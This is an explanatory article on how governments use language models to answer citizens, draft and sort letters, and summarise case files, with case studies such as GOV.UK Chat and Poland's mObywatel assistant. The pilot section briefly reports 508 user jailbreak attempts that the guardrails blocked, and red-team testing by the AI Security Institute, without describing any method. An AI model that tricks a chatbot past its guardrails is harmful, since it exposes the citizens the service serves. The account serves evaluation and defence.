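# How governments use language models to communicate with citizens

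## What official communication is and where language models enter it

Official communication is any message that a public body sends, in its public role, to the people it governs. Examples include tax reminders, flood warnings, replies to questions about parking permits, and national vaccination campaigns. A governing party's election leaflet is not official communication, because the party sends it, not the state.

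Governments now use language models for parts of this work. These programs learn from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to an instruction. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced the technology to a wide public, and officials began using it within months. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, lists 18 countries and regions whose governments had used such models by October 2023. The list includes even minor uses, such as the Israeli president writing conference speeches with ChatGPT. Three years later, the most visible use is a chatbot inside a government app or website, open to anyone with a phone.

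### Four kinds of official communication

Official messages fall into four kinds, which differ in who receives them, how serious a mistake would be, and what a language model does.

A lot of contact with the state begins with someone asking which form to use, what fee to pay, or when something is due. The public body replies to that person with general information. A wrong answer can lead to a wasted trip or a missed deadline, and one outdated web page can mislead thousands of people who ask the same question. Here, the language model writes the reply. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds the relevant passages in official documents, then the model writes an answer from them, which goes to the citizen without an official reading it first.

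Letters about one person's case have more serious consequences. A benefit decision or a tax demand may change the reader's income or start the time limit for an appeal. An official gives the model the facts of the case, and the model writes a first draft. Much then depends on human review, in which a named person checks the substance and can change the letter or stop it. Citizens rarely see this process. In Singapore, about 80% of the 150,000 public officers had used Pair Chat, the government's internal chatbot, by November 2025, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). Officers use it for all kinds of office work, so the figure does not show how many letters were drafted with it.

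Press releases, emergency warnings and campaigns go to everyone, and governments use language models to draft, translate or simplify them. An error reaches the whole population at once, though journalists and political opponents are also likely to catch it. In April 2023 the Japanese city of Yokosuka announced its trial of ChatGPT in a press release that ChatGPT had drafted and staff had proofread. The city disclosed this in a note at the end. Fukushima Prefecture used the same tool to write children's versions of its plans, according to CAICT.

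Communication also runs the other way, when people phone hotlines, file complaints and respond to consultations. Language models sort these messages by subject, route them to a department and summarise them. Mistakes are hard to notice, because a person whose complaint is misfiled hears nothing. Staff in Futian, a district of Shenzhen, used to need up to a month to sort and analyse requests from the public, and China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that an AI system now does it on a single command. The technical chief of Liaoning province's public hotline told China Daily (2025) that staff picked the right department about 85% of the time, and that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek raised this to over 95%.

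### From stored answers to written ones

Government chatbots are older than language models. The US immigration service had Emma, the tax authority had the Interactive Tax Assistant, which it still uses, and the student loan office had Aidan. Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied all three in *Automated Agencies*, written for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure. Emma identifies the topic of a typed question and shows a text on that topic. The tax assistant asks a series of preset multiple-choice questions and then gives an answer. Emma alone had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. Agencies mostly bought the software from outside vendors, but agency staff and lawyers approved what it displayed. One official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate".

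These systems were too rigid. Hirdaramani's *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?* describes how Ask Jamie, a chatbot on more than 70 Singapore government websites, recognised a question only if staff had anticipated its wording, so they wrote as many as 10 to 15 phrasings of each one.

A language model removes that chore. Training adjusts the program until it predicts well how a piece of text continues. Given an instruction, the model builds a reply by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment of a word. It can therefore handle bad spelling, slang and questions nobody foresaw. The same process can also produce a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or has no source, because training rewards fluent wording more directly than truth.

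Public bodies steer the model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the citizen does not see. An agency might tell the model to answer only from its own web pages, to stay off party politics and to give the helpline number when in doubt. The model can fail to follow these instructions. Agencies can combine several controls, as they do on Singapore's current platform for government chatbots, the *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)* from the state technology agency, GovTech. They tie the answers to their own documents, shape them with system instructions, and override them with prepared answers to common questions.

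In older systems, officials wrote the replies and software determined when to show them. A language model also writes the replies, which leaves officials in charge of its sources, instructions and tests. Some governments, including Estonia's, have chosen not to make this change. Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments* reports that Estonia's chatbots still infer what users want from key words, and that the BBC judged them unlikely to give wrong or misleading answers.

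Stored answers can also mislead people. Blank and Osofsky entered the case of a student on an athletic scholarship into the Interactive Tax Assistant. It classed the scholarship as taxable because the student received it in return for services. It never asked whether the college could cancel the money if she were injured, although the tax authority's own 1977 ruling depends on that point. Lawyers had vetted the tool, but it could still lead a family to pay tax they might not owe.

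### Who stands between the ministry and the citizen

Citizens see the government's name on a government chatbot, but several organisations are usually behind it. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work, in this case the public body. A cloud company may rent out access to the model, and a contractor may build the chatbot, connect it to the official documents and keep it running.

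GovTech, the digital ministry and a government service agency developed Singapore's newest public chatbot, chat.gov.sg, with OpenAI, according to the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service*. For the VICA chatbots, GovTech used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and other firms added the links to WhatsApp and Telegram. Britain's GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, names Google as the technology partner for America.gov, the federal portal that opened in September 2026.

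A longer chain makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an error. If a chatbot quotes the wrong passport fee, the ministry may have left an old page online, the contractor's search may have fetched the page for a different passport, or the model may have made the number up. A different party is responsible for each fault, and the citizen cannot tell which one occurred. The problem is often in the ministry's own documents. When Poland built an assistant for mObywatel, its national citizen app, the team found that official documents were sometimes outdated and almost never in a consistent format. It therefore limited the assistant to sources controlled by the digital ministry, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026).

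Poland's assistant also depends on fewer outside companies. It uses PLLuM, a Polish language model that the digital ministry launched in February 2025 and released for anyone to download. Notes from Poland's *Poland launches Polish large language model* (2025) reports that the minister called it a step towards "digital sovereignty". The state runs the model on its own infrastructure, so no outside company can read the conversations. However, the model is smaller and more specialised, and the usual ways of writing instructions had to be adjusted for it.

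### What sets a government apart from a company

A public body speaks with legal authority, unlike a shop, whose customers can complain, sue or buy elsewhere if its chatbot gets the returns policy wrong. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) explains that agencies have a duty both to enforce the law and to explain it, so the office that tells people how to fill in a tax return can also penalise them for filling it in wrongly. Most people have no lawyer to check the explanation, which makes it "practically binding" on them. Yet every official Blank and Osofsky interviewed in 2021 agreed that users could not legally rely on the chatbots' statements. None of the agencies published an archive of past answers either, so users could show what a chatbot had told them only if they had saved a copy.

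Citizens often cannot go elsewhere, because a country has one tax authority and one passport office. Better-off people can at least pay for a second opinion. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* argues that people who cannot afford an adviser are the most likely to use automated guidance and the least able to spot an error.

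In a democracy with competing parties, a public body also has a duty to be neutral between them. Its job includes explaining the government's policy, but it also serves people who voted against that policy and will serve the next government. Some countries put part of this duty into law, as the United States does by limiting the use of public money for propaganda. The duty affects how chatbots are designed. The Polish assistant, for example, has instructions to keep to official documentation and give no opinions. Public bodies in a one-party state have no such duty. China's national guidelines for language models in government begin with an instruction that departments take Xi Jinping Thought as their guide.

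*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation of models for government use, points out that governments are also in the odd position of writing the rules on ethical AI for everybody else while using AI in their own services.

### Where governments use them now

Standerski (2026), a secretary of state at the digital ministry, told parliament that the Polish assistant went live on 31 December 2025. It is part of an app whose digital identity card has more than 10.5 million active users. People used the assistant 600,000 times in its first two months. Votes on individual answers were 62% positive, but among users who rated a whole conversation, 44% called it good or very good and 44% called it bad or very bad. These figures cover only people who chose to leave a rating, and they may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed.

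Brazil's government goes a step further by starting the conversation itself. In January 2026 it sent students a message announcing the results of the national school-leaving exam and offering help with university applications through the GOV.BR chatbot. OECD's *GOV.BR Chatbot* (2026) reports that the message reached 6 million students and had an interaction rate of 3.5%, or roughly 210,000 people if the rate covers everyone reached. The chatbot resolved 65% of queries without human help. The team took that figure from platform analytics, which reliably record whether a human had to step in but are a poor measure of whether the advice was right. Another 144 agencies are preparing their own assistants.

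Malta's government portal added an AI chatbot comparatively early, in 2023. It takes questions in Maltese or English and offers a human agent when it cannot help. The service is small, with about 40,000 interactions in its first eight months, according to OECD's *AI chatbot* (2025).

China has moved fastest, mostly through its local governments. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count that 72 provincial and city governments had deployed the company's technology by early March. Guiyang used it for a chatbot and for its 12345 hotline, the number that residents of Chinese cities call to complain to the authorities. Beijing used an "AI civil servant" to advise businesses on registration.

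The central government followed that October with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The uses it recommends include answering the public's questions, drafting documents, sorting incoming calls and analysing public feedback. It limits models to a "supportive" role and requires departments to label the output, warn users of its limits and review content in services for the public. For question answering and drafting, departments should use only models on file with the regulator, and counties should normally share the models of the government above them instead of building their own.

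Singapore's VICA platform hosts more than 100 chatbots, about a fifth of them for officials only, and they receive over 800,000 queries a month. The newer chat.gov.sg, still in a test phase in August 2026, points people to schemes that may suit them, but according to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, it does not assess eligibility or submit applications. Ukraine's Diia assistant goes further, and citizens can ask it for an income certificate and receive the document.

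South Korea plans to open a free state AI service on 15 December 2026, with a chatbot for taxes and official certificates. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae-myung wants the service so that national data stays in the country, and that the science minister says it is almost 90% as good as some paid foreign services.

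Malaysia shut down the chatbot on its MyGOV portal in 2025 after it gave inaccurate and nonsensical answers, and launched a new one in August 2026. Wong (2026) found in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* that the new chatbot still makes mistakes.

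## Chatbots that answer citizens' questions

A chatbot built on retrieval-augmented generation processes a question in several steps, and errors can occur at any of them. The steps are easiest to follow in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, because its developers have published their methods, test results and an official transparency record. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype in July 2023 on OpenAI's technology. It later moved to Anthropic's models and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026.

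### One question's path through GOV.UK Chat

That month a tester asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return their "heating payment", meaning the Winter Fuel Payment. Pensioners have to repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000. The question comes from *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a trial by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on tax for people with little money.

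Britain's GOV.UK chatbot draws on only part of the government website, which has more than 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or would make poor material for a chatbot. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes a version in which about 100,000 pages remained. The tax authority's manuals are not among the sources, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so on tax the chatbot has only the general guidance for the public.

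Software then cuts each page into chunks along its headings. A chunk that reads "you must repay it if your income is over the limit" is useless without the heading that names the payment, so each chunk keeps the headings above it and a description of its page. The 2023 prototype used whole pages and sometimes failed to answer because a page was too long for the model. The 2025 version split the 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 chunks.

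A second, smaller model, Amazon's Titan, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings by comparing the lists. When an editor publishes or changes a page on GOV.UK, the new version goes to the chatbot's index automatically.

When the pensioner presses send, a simple pattern check looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user why. Names and illnesses have no fixed pattern, so this check misses them. Next, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model sorts the question by intent, such as a greeting, a request for personal advice, or something that government guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot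 can ask the user to clarify. A guardrail blocks harmful or inappropriate questions before the model writes any answer.

The question also gets an embedding, and the search returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, so "heating payment" can lead to a page about the Winter Fuel Payment. A page can be close in meaning but out of date or not authoritative, so a second step re-ranks the results using a weight for each type of document. The developers set these weights by reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK with content design specialists.

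The chatbot sends the best chunks to Claude along with the question. Its system prompt tells the model to answer only from those chunks, write in GOV.UK's style and cite the pages it used. If the chunks cover only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance. Despite these instructions, the model may still draw on what it learned in training. Matthew Gregory, a data scientist on the project, wrote that prompting made the 2023 prototype rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

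Finally, a language model checks the draft for personal advice, tone, language and quality. The system sends only drafts that pass to the user's phone, with links to the source pages. The developers would like to show answers as the model writes them, as commercial chatbots do, but they would first need to redesign the guardrails.

The team tests changes to this chain against six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK text that the search found.
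- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system deals properly with questions outside its scope.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK bears out every fact in the answer.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the system performs consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content stays low.

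The answer to the pensioner shows why accuracy and completeness are separate items. It opened with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment," which is correct if the pension is the person's only income but wrong if they also have £3,000 of rent or interest. Further down, the answer suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the right page. The search had therefore worked and the model had the condition, but it put the condition after a flat "No", where a hurried reader might not reach it.

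The developers rely on users to catch such errors. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, says new users see three messages: one explains what the chatbot is for, one asks them to double-check answers, and one explains how the government uses the conversation data. The request to double-check addresses a problem from the earliest trial. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users played down or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

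### What the pilots measured

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of two public pilots that came before the launch. The first ran on the web. In the second, people used a test version of the GOV.UK app on their iPhones for four weeks.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
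| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

The web pilot also included 99 remote usability tests, in which each participant had five timed tasks, and diaries that 15 people kept for a week.

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Answers that failed were often correct on one part of the question but didn't address another.

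The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, then out of every 100 such questions, about 79 got a fully accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none. For a public service, the unanswered questions are probably less worrying than the flawed answers, because people who get no answer know they need to look elsewhere.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The team deliberately chose a slower, more accurate model, and the 144 participants in a separate study were more satisfied with simulated faster replies. People said that the chatbot saved them time and, in some cases, a phone call. But according to the transparency record, the chatbot was only "comparable" to GOV.UK's search box in the trials, though it was faster and easier than browsing the site. Its advantage over search was that it could combine several pages.

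Users also made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the guardrails stopped all of them. However, most of these attempts probably came from curious members of the public. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, attacked the chatbot more systematically. It found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

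The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, which is 33 and 29 of the 45 people who responded. The 73% figure is the best one for publicity but also the weakest. Sampling error alone means the true share who found the chatbot useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. The respondents were also only 7% of the people in the pilot, and people who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't.

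Satisfaction has also barely changed since the 2023 trial, when nearly 70% of 157 respondents called the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. That version ran on a much weaker model, and ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* quotes a senior official who described some of its hallucinations as "challenging, or abusive, or even seductive". The samples are too small to rule out an improvement, but if better answers don't make users noticeably happier, satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, probably because people asking tax questions can't tell whether the replies are right.

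### What testers have found since the launch

The app offered the chatbot from 26 March 2026 without publicity. By mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot performed as well as it had in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The most popular subjects were tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

Outsiders then started testing the chatbot, including the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG). The chatbot correctly told LITRG that £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 at which savings income requires a tax return, and added that other circumstances might still require one. But when LITRG asked whether capital gains tax is due on a house given to a sister, it said none would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum. LITRG concluded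 that the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but noted that it had tried far fewer questions than the government had.

Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts a test that The Times ran at the launch. The newspaper asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. There is a limit, which excludes anyone who expects an adjusted net income of more than £100,000. A parent at exactly £100,000 is still eligible, so the chatbot's conclusion may have been right. But a parent who read that answer and then accepted a bonus would lose the support without knowing why.

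In all three faulty answers, the model gave the general rule and left out or buried the condition that decides the case. A groundedness test can miss this error because each sentence may match something on GOV.UK. Clarifying questions may not help either, since the chatbot asks them when the wording is ambiguous. The pensioner's question was clearly worded but didn't mention whether they had any other income. Older systems had the same weakness. The American tax tool, for example, never asked whether a college could cancel a scholarship.

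Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Public Sector Network objects that a person on a helpline can ask for more information, look up the caller's case or pass it to a specialist, and that the accuracy score doesn't measure any of this. The objection is fair, although helpline staff also make mistakes. The published account of the pilots describes tests in which the chatbot beat consumer AI assistants on government questions, but it mentions no test against helpline staff.

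The comparison matters because the government wants the chatbot to take over calls that people now answer. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that some call centres receive about 100,000 calls a day, and that the science and technology department believes up to half concern things the chatbot could deal with. If the chatbot answered 50,000 questions a day with 90% accuracy, about 5,000 of its answers would be flawed. Some would have trivial omissions, and others would be like the answer about the sister's house.

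### How models do without the official text

Many people ask an ordinary chatbot their questions without ever opening a government app. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models answer such questions from their training alone, with no search or retrieved pages. The work, mainly from the Open Data Institute, a London research body, also gives some idea of the performance that retrieval has to improve on.

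The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, write questions and answers from them. To make the questions sound like they came from real people, they had the model imitate posts on forums such as Reddit and invent a person behind each question, with an age, a region and an income level. The resulting dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions, each with a reference answer. The researchers then tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and another four, from OpenAI, on a sample of 500.

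Scoring works by counting facts. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, splits the reference answer into single facts and the tested model's answer into single claims. The same small model then decides, claim by claim, whether the reference supports it. The score, F1@K, combines two numbers:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims the model made
- Recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference, with a ceiling of 1
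- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer has 8 facts, and a model makes 12 claims, of which the reference supports 7. Precision is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and recall is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The score is their harmonic mean, 0.70. The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower number, so good recall cannot make up for poor precision.

The paper describes the effect of extra claims in two ways, and the formula fully matches neither. According to one passage, the score penalises redundancy and excessive length; according to another, it disregards claims beyond the number of facts in the reference. Unsupported extra claims lower the score considerably, even if they are true, because "unsupported" means only that the reference answer does not contain them. If the model in the example makes 20 claims instead of 12, still with 7 supported, precision falls to 0.35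 and the score to 0.50. Repeating a supported claim does not lower the score. A model that states one correct fact eight times has 8 supported claims out of 8 and a perfect score, although the reader has learned only one of the eight facts. One reason the paper gives for choosing the formula is to prevent this trick.

The results suggest that this happens in practice. These are five of the eleven models:

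| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | +6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | +5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | +14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | +5.7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku got the highest mean score even though its answers made almost 17 more claims than the reference on average. If each reference fact could support only one claim, an answer with that many extra claims would need a reference of about 57 facts to score 0.87. The reference answers average 499 characters, far too short to hold 57 facts. Many claims must therefore have been matched to the same few facts, either because the answers were repetitive or because the small judge was too lenient. Majithia and colleagues found repeated and loosely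 related material in the longest answers. They also checked 100 outputs by hand and found only minor differences between the judge and people.

Under this formula, a model that stops repeating itself can lose points without getting any facts wrong, which weakens one of the researchers' more surprising findings. When they showed the models three sample answers, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute takes this to mean that models become less accurate when they have to be concise.

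Two other results are more reliable. The first is that models almost never decline to answer. Refusal rates in the basic test ranged from 0% to 1.4%, and the software that detects refusals is wrong about once in 150 answers, so most of these rates are hard to tell from zero. The second is that scores vary widely from one question to the next. ChatGPT 5.2 has a median score of 0.956 but a mean of only 0.810, which means that most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad, and a citizen cannot tell which kind they received.

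The reference answers also have flaws. The benchmark treats each one as a perfect representation of the official text, but one example printed in the paper says that a payment usually arrives within 3 weeks and then that it can take up to 10 days. The question it answers comes from an employer who cannot afford to refund a worker's tax, but the invented person asking it is under 18. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the ranking matters less than the overall pattern of results.

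### Official archive or open web

GOV.UK Chat declines 12% of the questions in its scope because it is allowed to use only one website. One possible remedy is to let the model search the whole web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Iceland, ahead of the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The service tested, Evrópuvefur, is a borderline case of official communication because the foreign ministry pays for it but the University of Iceland runs it with editorial independence.

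A model wrote 287 questions that covered the public debate, and Google's Gemini answered each one twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the web freely. For the web searches, it was instructed to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Before the service opened to the public, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven points and flagged any cited source they thought unsuitable.

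Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, or 35%. Most flags were for untrustworthiness, typically because the page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. The figure for the archive was 6%, but reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date, so the two percentages measure different things. A flag was usually one person's judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that experts on the EU may look pro-EU to others.

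Reviewers found that 91.5% of answers drawn from the web addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those drawn from the archive, which had no article newer than 2013. When the archive had nothing suitable, the model usually indicated this instead of making up an answer. Among answers that did address the question, reviewers judged 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. Factual accuracy was about the same for both.

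Web answers with a flagged source read about as well, and stayed on topic about as often, as answers without one. Readers would therefore have had little warning of a weak source from the prose, so someone has to check the sources directly.

The researchers also tested whether instructions can solve the problem by running the web questions with and without a list of trusted sites in the system prompt. Adding the list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Sites missing from the list aren't necessarily bad, so this measures compliance with the prompt rather than source quality, but it shows that a prompt gives little control over which sources a chatbot cites. If a public body wants a chatbot to use only certain sources, it has to restrict the search itself, as GOV.UK Chat does.

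Even the set-up of the test changed the results. In the main study, the chatbot never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the test of the list, which was run a few days apart from the main study and used a different output format, the chatbot cited RÚV 50 times in each run. An audit of one version of a chatbot may therefore be of little use for judging the next version.

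### Refusals as a policy choice

Declining to answer protects citizens when a chatbot's sources don't cover their question, but it can also protect the government. America.gov, the US federal portal, launched its chatbot on 29 September 2026. The same day, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported that the chatbot's answers, drawn from government sources, contradicted many of President Trump's statements, including his false claim that he won the 2020 election. A day later, the chatbot had stopped answering some political questions, according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users still got an answer while others got a refusal.

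The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports speculation that the administration had interfered, and adds that the chatbot went on contradicting other claims by Trump. The pullback may have a neutral explanation, since many public chatbots avoid party politics by design, although who won an election is a matter of official record. The episode shows how quickly a deployer can change what a chatbot will discuss. Anyone with an old copy of a government web page can see what an agency has edited, but the public can see the effect of a changed system prompt or guardrail only if people happened to ask the same question before and after.

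### Who pays for a wrong answer

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gives advice to businesses, is the best-known failure among these chatbots. In 2024 journalists found that it advised businesses to break the law, for example by telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept it online and strengthened the warnings. In January 2026 news outlets reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to close it to save money.

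An employer who followed that advice would still have broken the law. The American officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed agreed that users could not legally rely on their chatbots, and American courts treat advice from human officials similarly. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked his former employer how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an outdated rule, he followed it, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the government may not pay out money that Congress has not authorised, whatever its officials have said.

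English courts are somewhat more willing to hold a public body to what it has said, but they look for a clear, unqualified statement. A chatbot answer with a warning to check the source hardly fits that description. LITRG tells users that they remain responsible for getting their tax right and advises them to take screenshots of the answers.

In Canada, by contrast, a tribunal held a company liable for its chatbot's wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled this out. The British Columbia tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected Air Canada's arguments that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions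 and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

GOV.UK Chat depends on users doing just that. The case does not bind British courts, and a tribunal can order an airline to honour a discount more easily than a court can order a tax authority to ignore a tax. There is also a practical argument for treating the state more leniently. If every wrong answer cost public money, agencies might go back to publishing long web pages that few people understand.

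A tax authority could, however, collect the tax the law requires from the person who gave a house to a sister, but waive the fine and interest if that person had followed the chatbot's answer. This would require proof of what the chatbot wrote. The British government stores each question and answer for 12 months, but only the chatbot's team has access, and a tax dispute can begin after that period.

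## Letters and notices about a person's own case

A letter from a benefits office concerns one named person and may cut their income. It also gives them a copy to show a tribunal, which a chatbot's answer often doesn't. Language models now help sort incoming post, summarise files, draft replies, and put official notices into simpler words or another language.

### Sorting the post and summarising the file

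Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, scans about 25,000 letters a day that its automatic rules can't handle, mostly because the sender didn't use one of its forms. According to its November 2025 transparency record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, software converts each scan to text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. A model then checks the text for signs that the writer is in trouble, such as suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse or drug misuse. If it finds none, a second step labels the letter by subject, for example "change of address".

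The department uses BART, a model Facebook researchers published in 2019, to classify letters rather than write them. This version was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The department turns each label into a sentence, and the model estimates how strongly the letter supports it. Staff set the minimum estimate that puts a letter on the urgent list. Lowering it identifies more people in danger but also produces more false alarms.

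Before launch, the department tested the system on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Staff then checked its output by hand every day, but the department has not published a miss rate. This is little evidence for a system that processes 25,000 letters a day. However, the old procedures still run alongside it, analysts check the urgent list, and the tool plays no part in decisions about benefits, which lowers the stakes. DWP also scans the two million messages a month that claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send through their online journals, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

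The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested a language model that summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), some caseworkers received the summaries and others didn't. Those with summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes faster per case, a saving of 32% according to the caseworkers' own logs.

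A sample of decisions showed no difference in quality between the two groups. But specialists had first read every summary and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the result applies only to checked summaries. The time specialists spend checking would also reduce the 23 minutes saved. The summaries were slow to verify because they didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister confirms the 9% figure and says the Home Office had not yet put the tool into operation.

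Hopkins argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a plausible summary can change the meaning of a whole record, because the next official relies on it to see what is relevant and what looks settled. A letter drafted from a faulty summary would repeat the error in the government's name.

### What a notice must contain

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court also required timely notice with the reasons, so that people could prepare for the hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

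For Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, federal rules turn the duty into a list. A notice that ends someone's coverage must contain:

- the action and the date it takes effect
- the specific reasons for it
- the regulation or change in law behind it
- the right to a hearing and how to request one
- the circumstances in which coverage continues until the hearing is decided.

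In January 2026, after a six-day trial, a federal court ruled that Florida's letters ending people's Medicaid because of their income "border on the incomprehensible", according to Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) in *Case Explainer*. The National Health Law Program, which published the explainer, helped bring the case. The court stopped these terminations until the state sends families notices with the facts of their own case, including the household size and income it used, according to Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid*. It also ordered the state to send new notices to people who had lost coverage since March 2023 and had not got it back. An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026.

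The case concerned standard forms rather than AI, but it shows how much detail a court may demand in such notices. Any model that drafts or rewrites them has to preserve that detail.

### Templates, generated passages and free drafts

With a fixed template, officials write the text once and software fills in the name, the amount and the date. Lawyers can check the wording before anyone receives it. But a bad template repeats the same fault in every letter, as Florida's did, and a person with an unusual case gets whichever standard paragraph comes closest.

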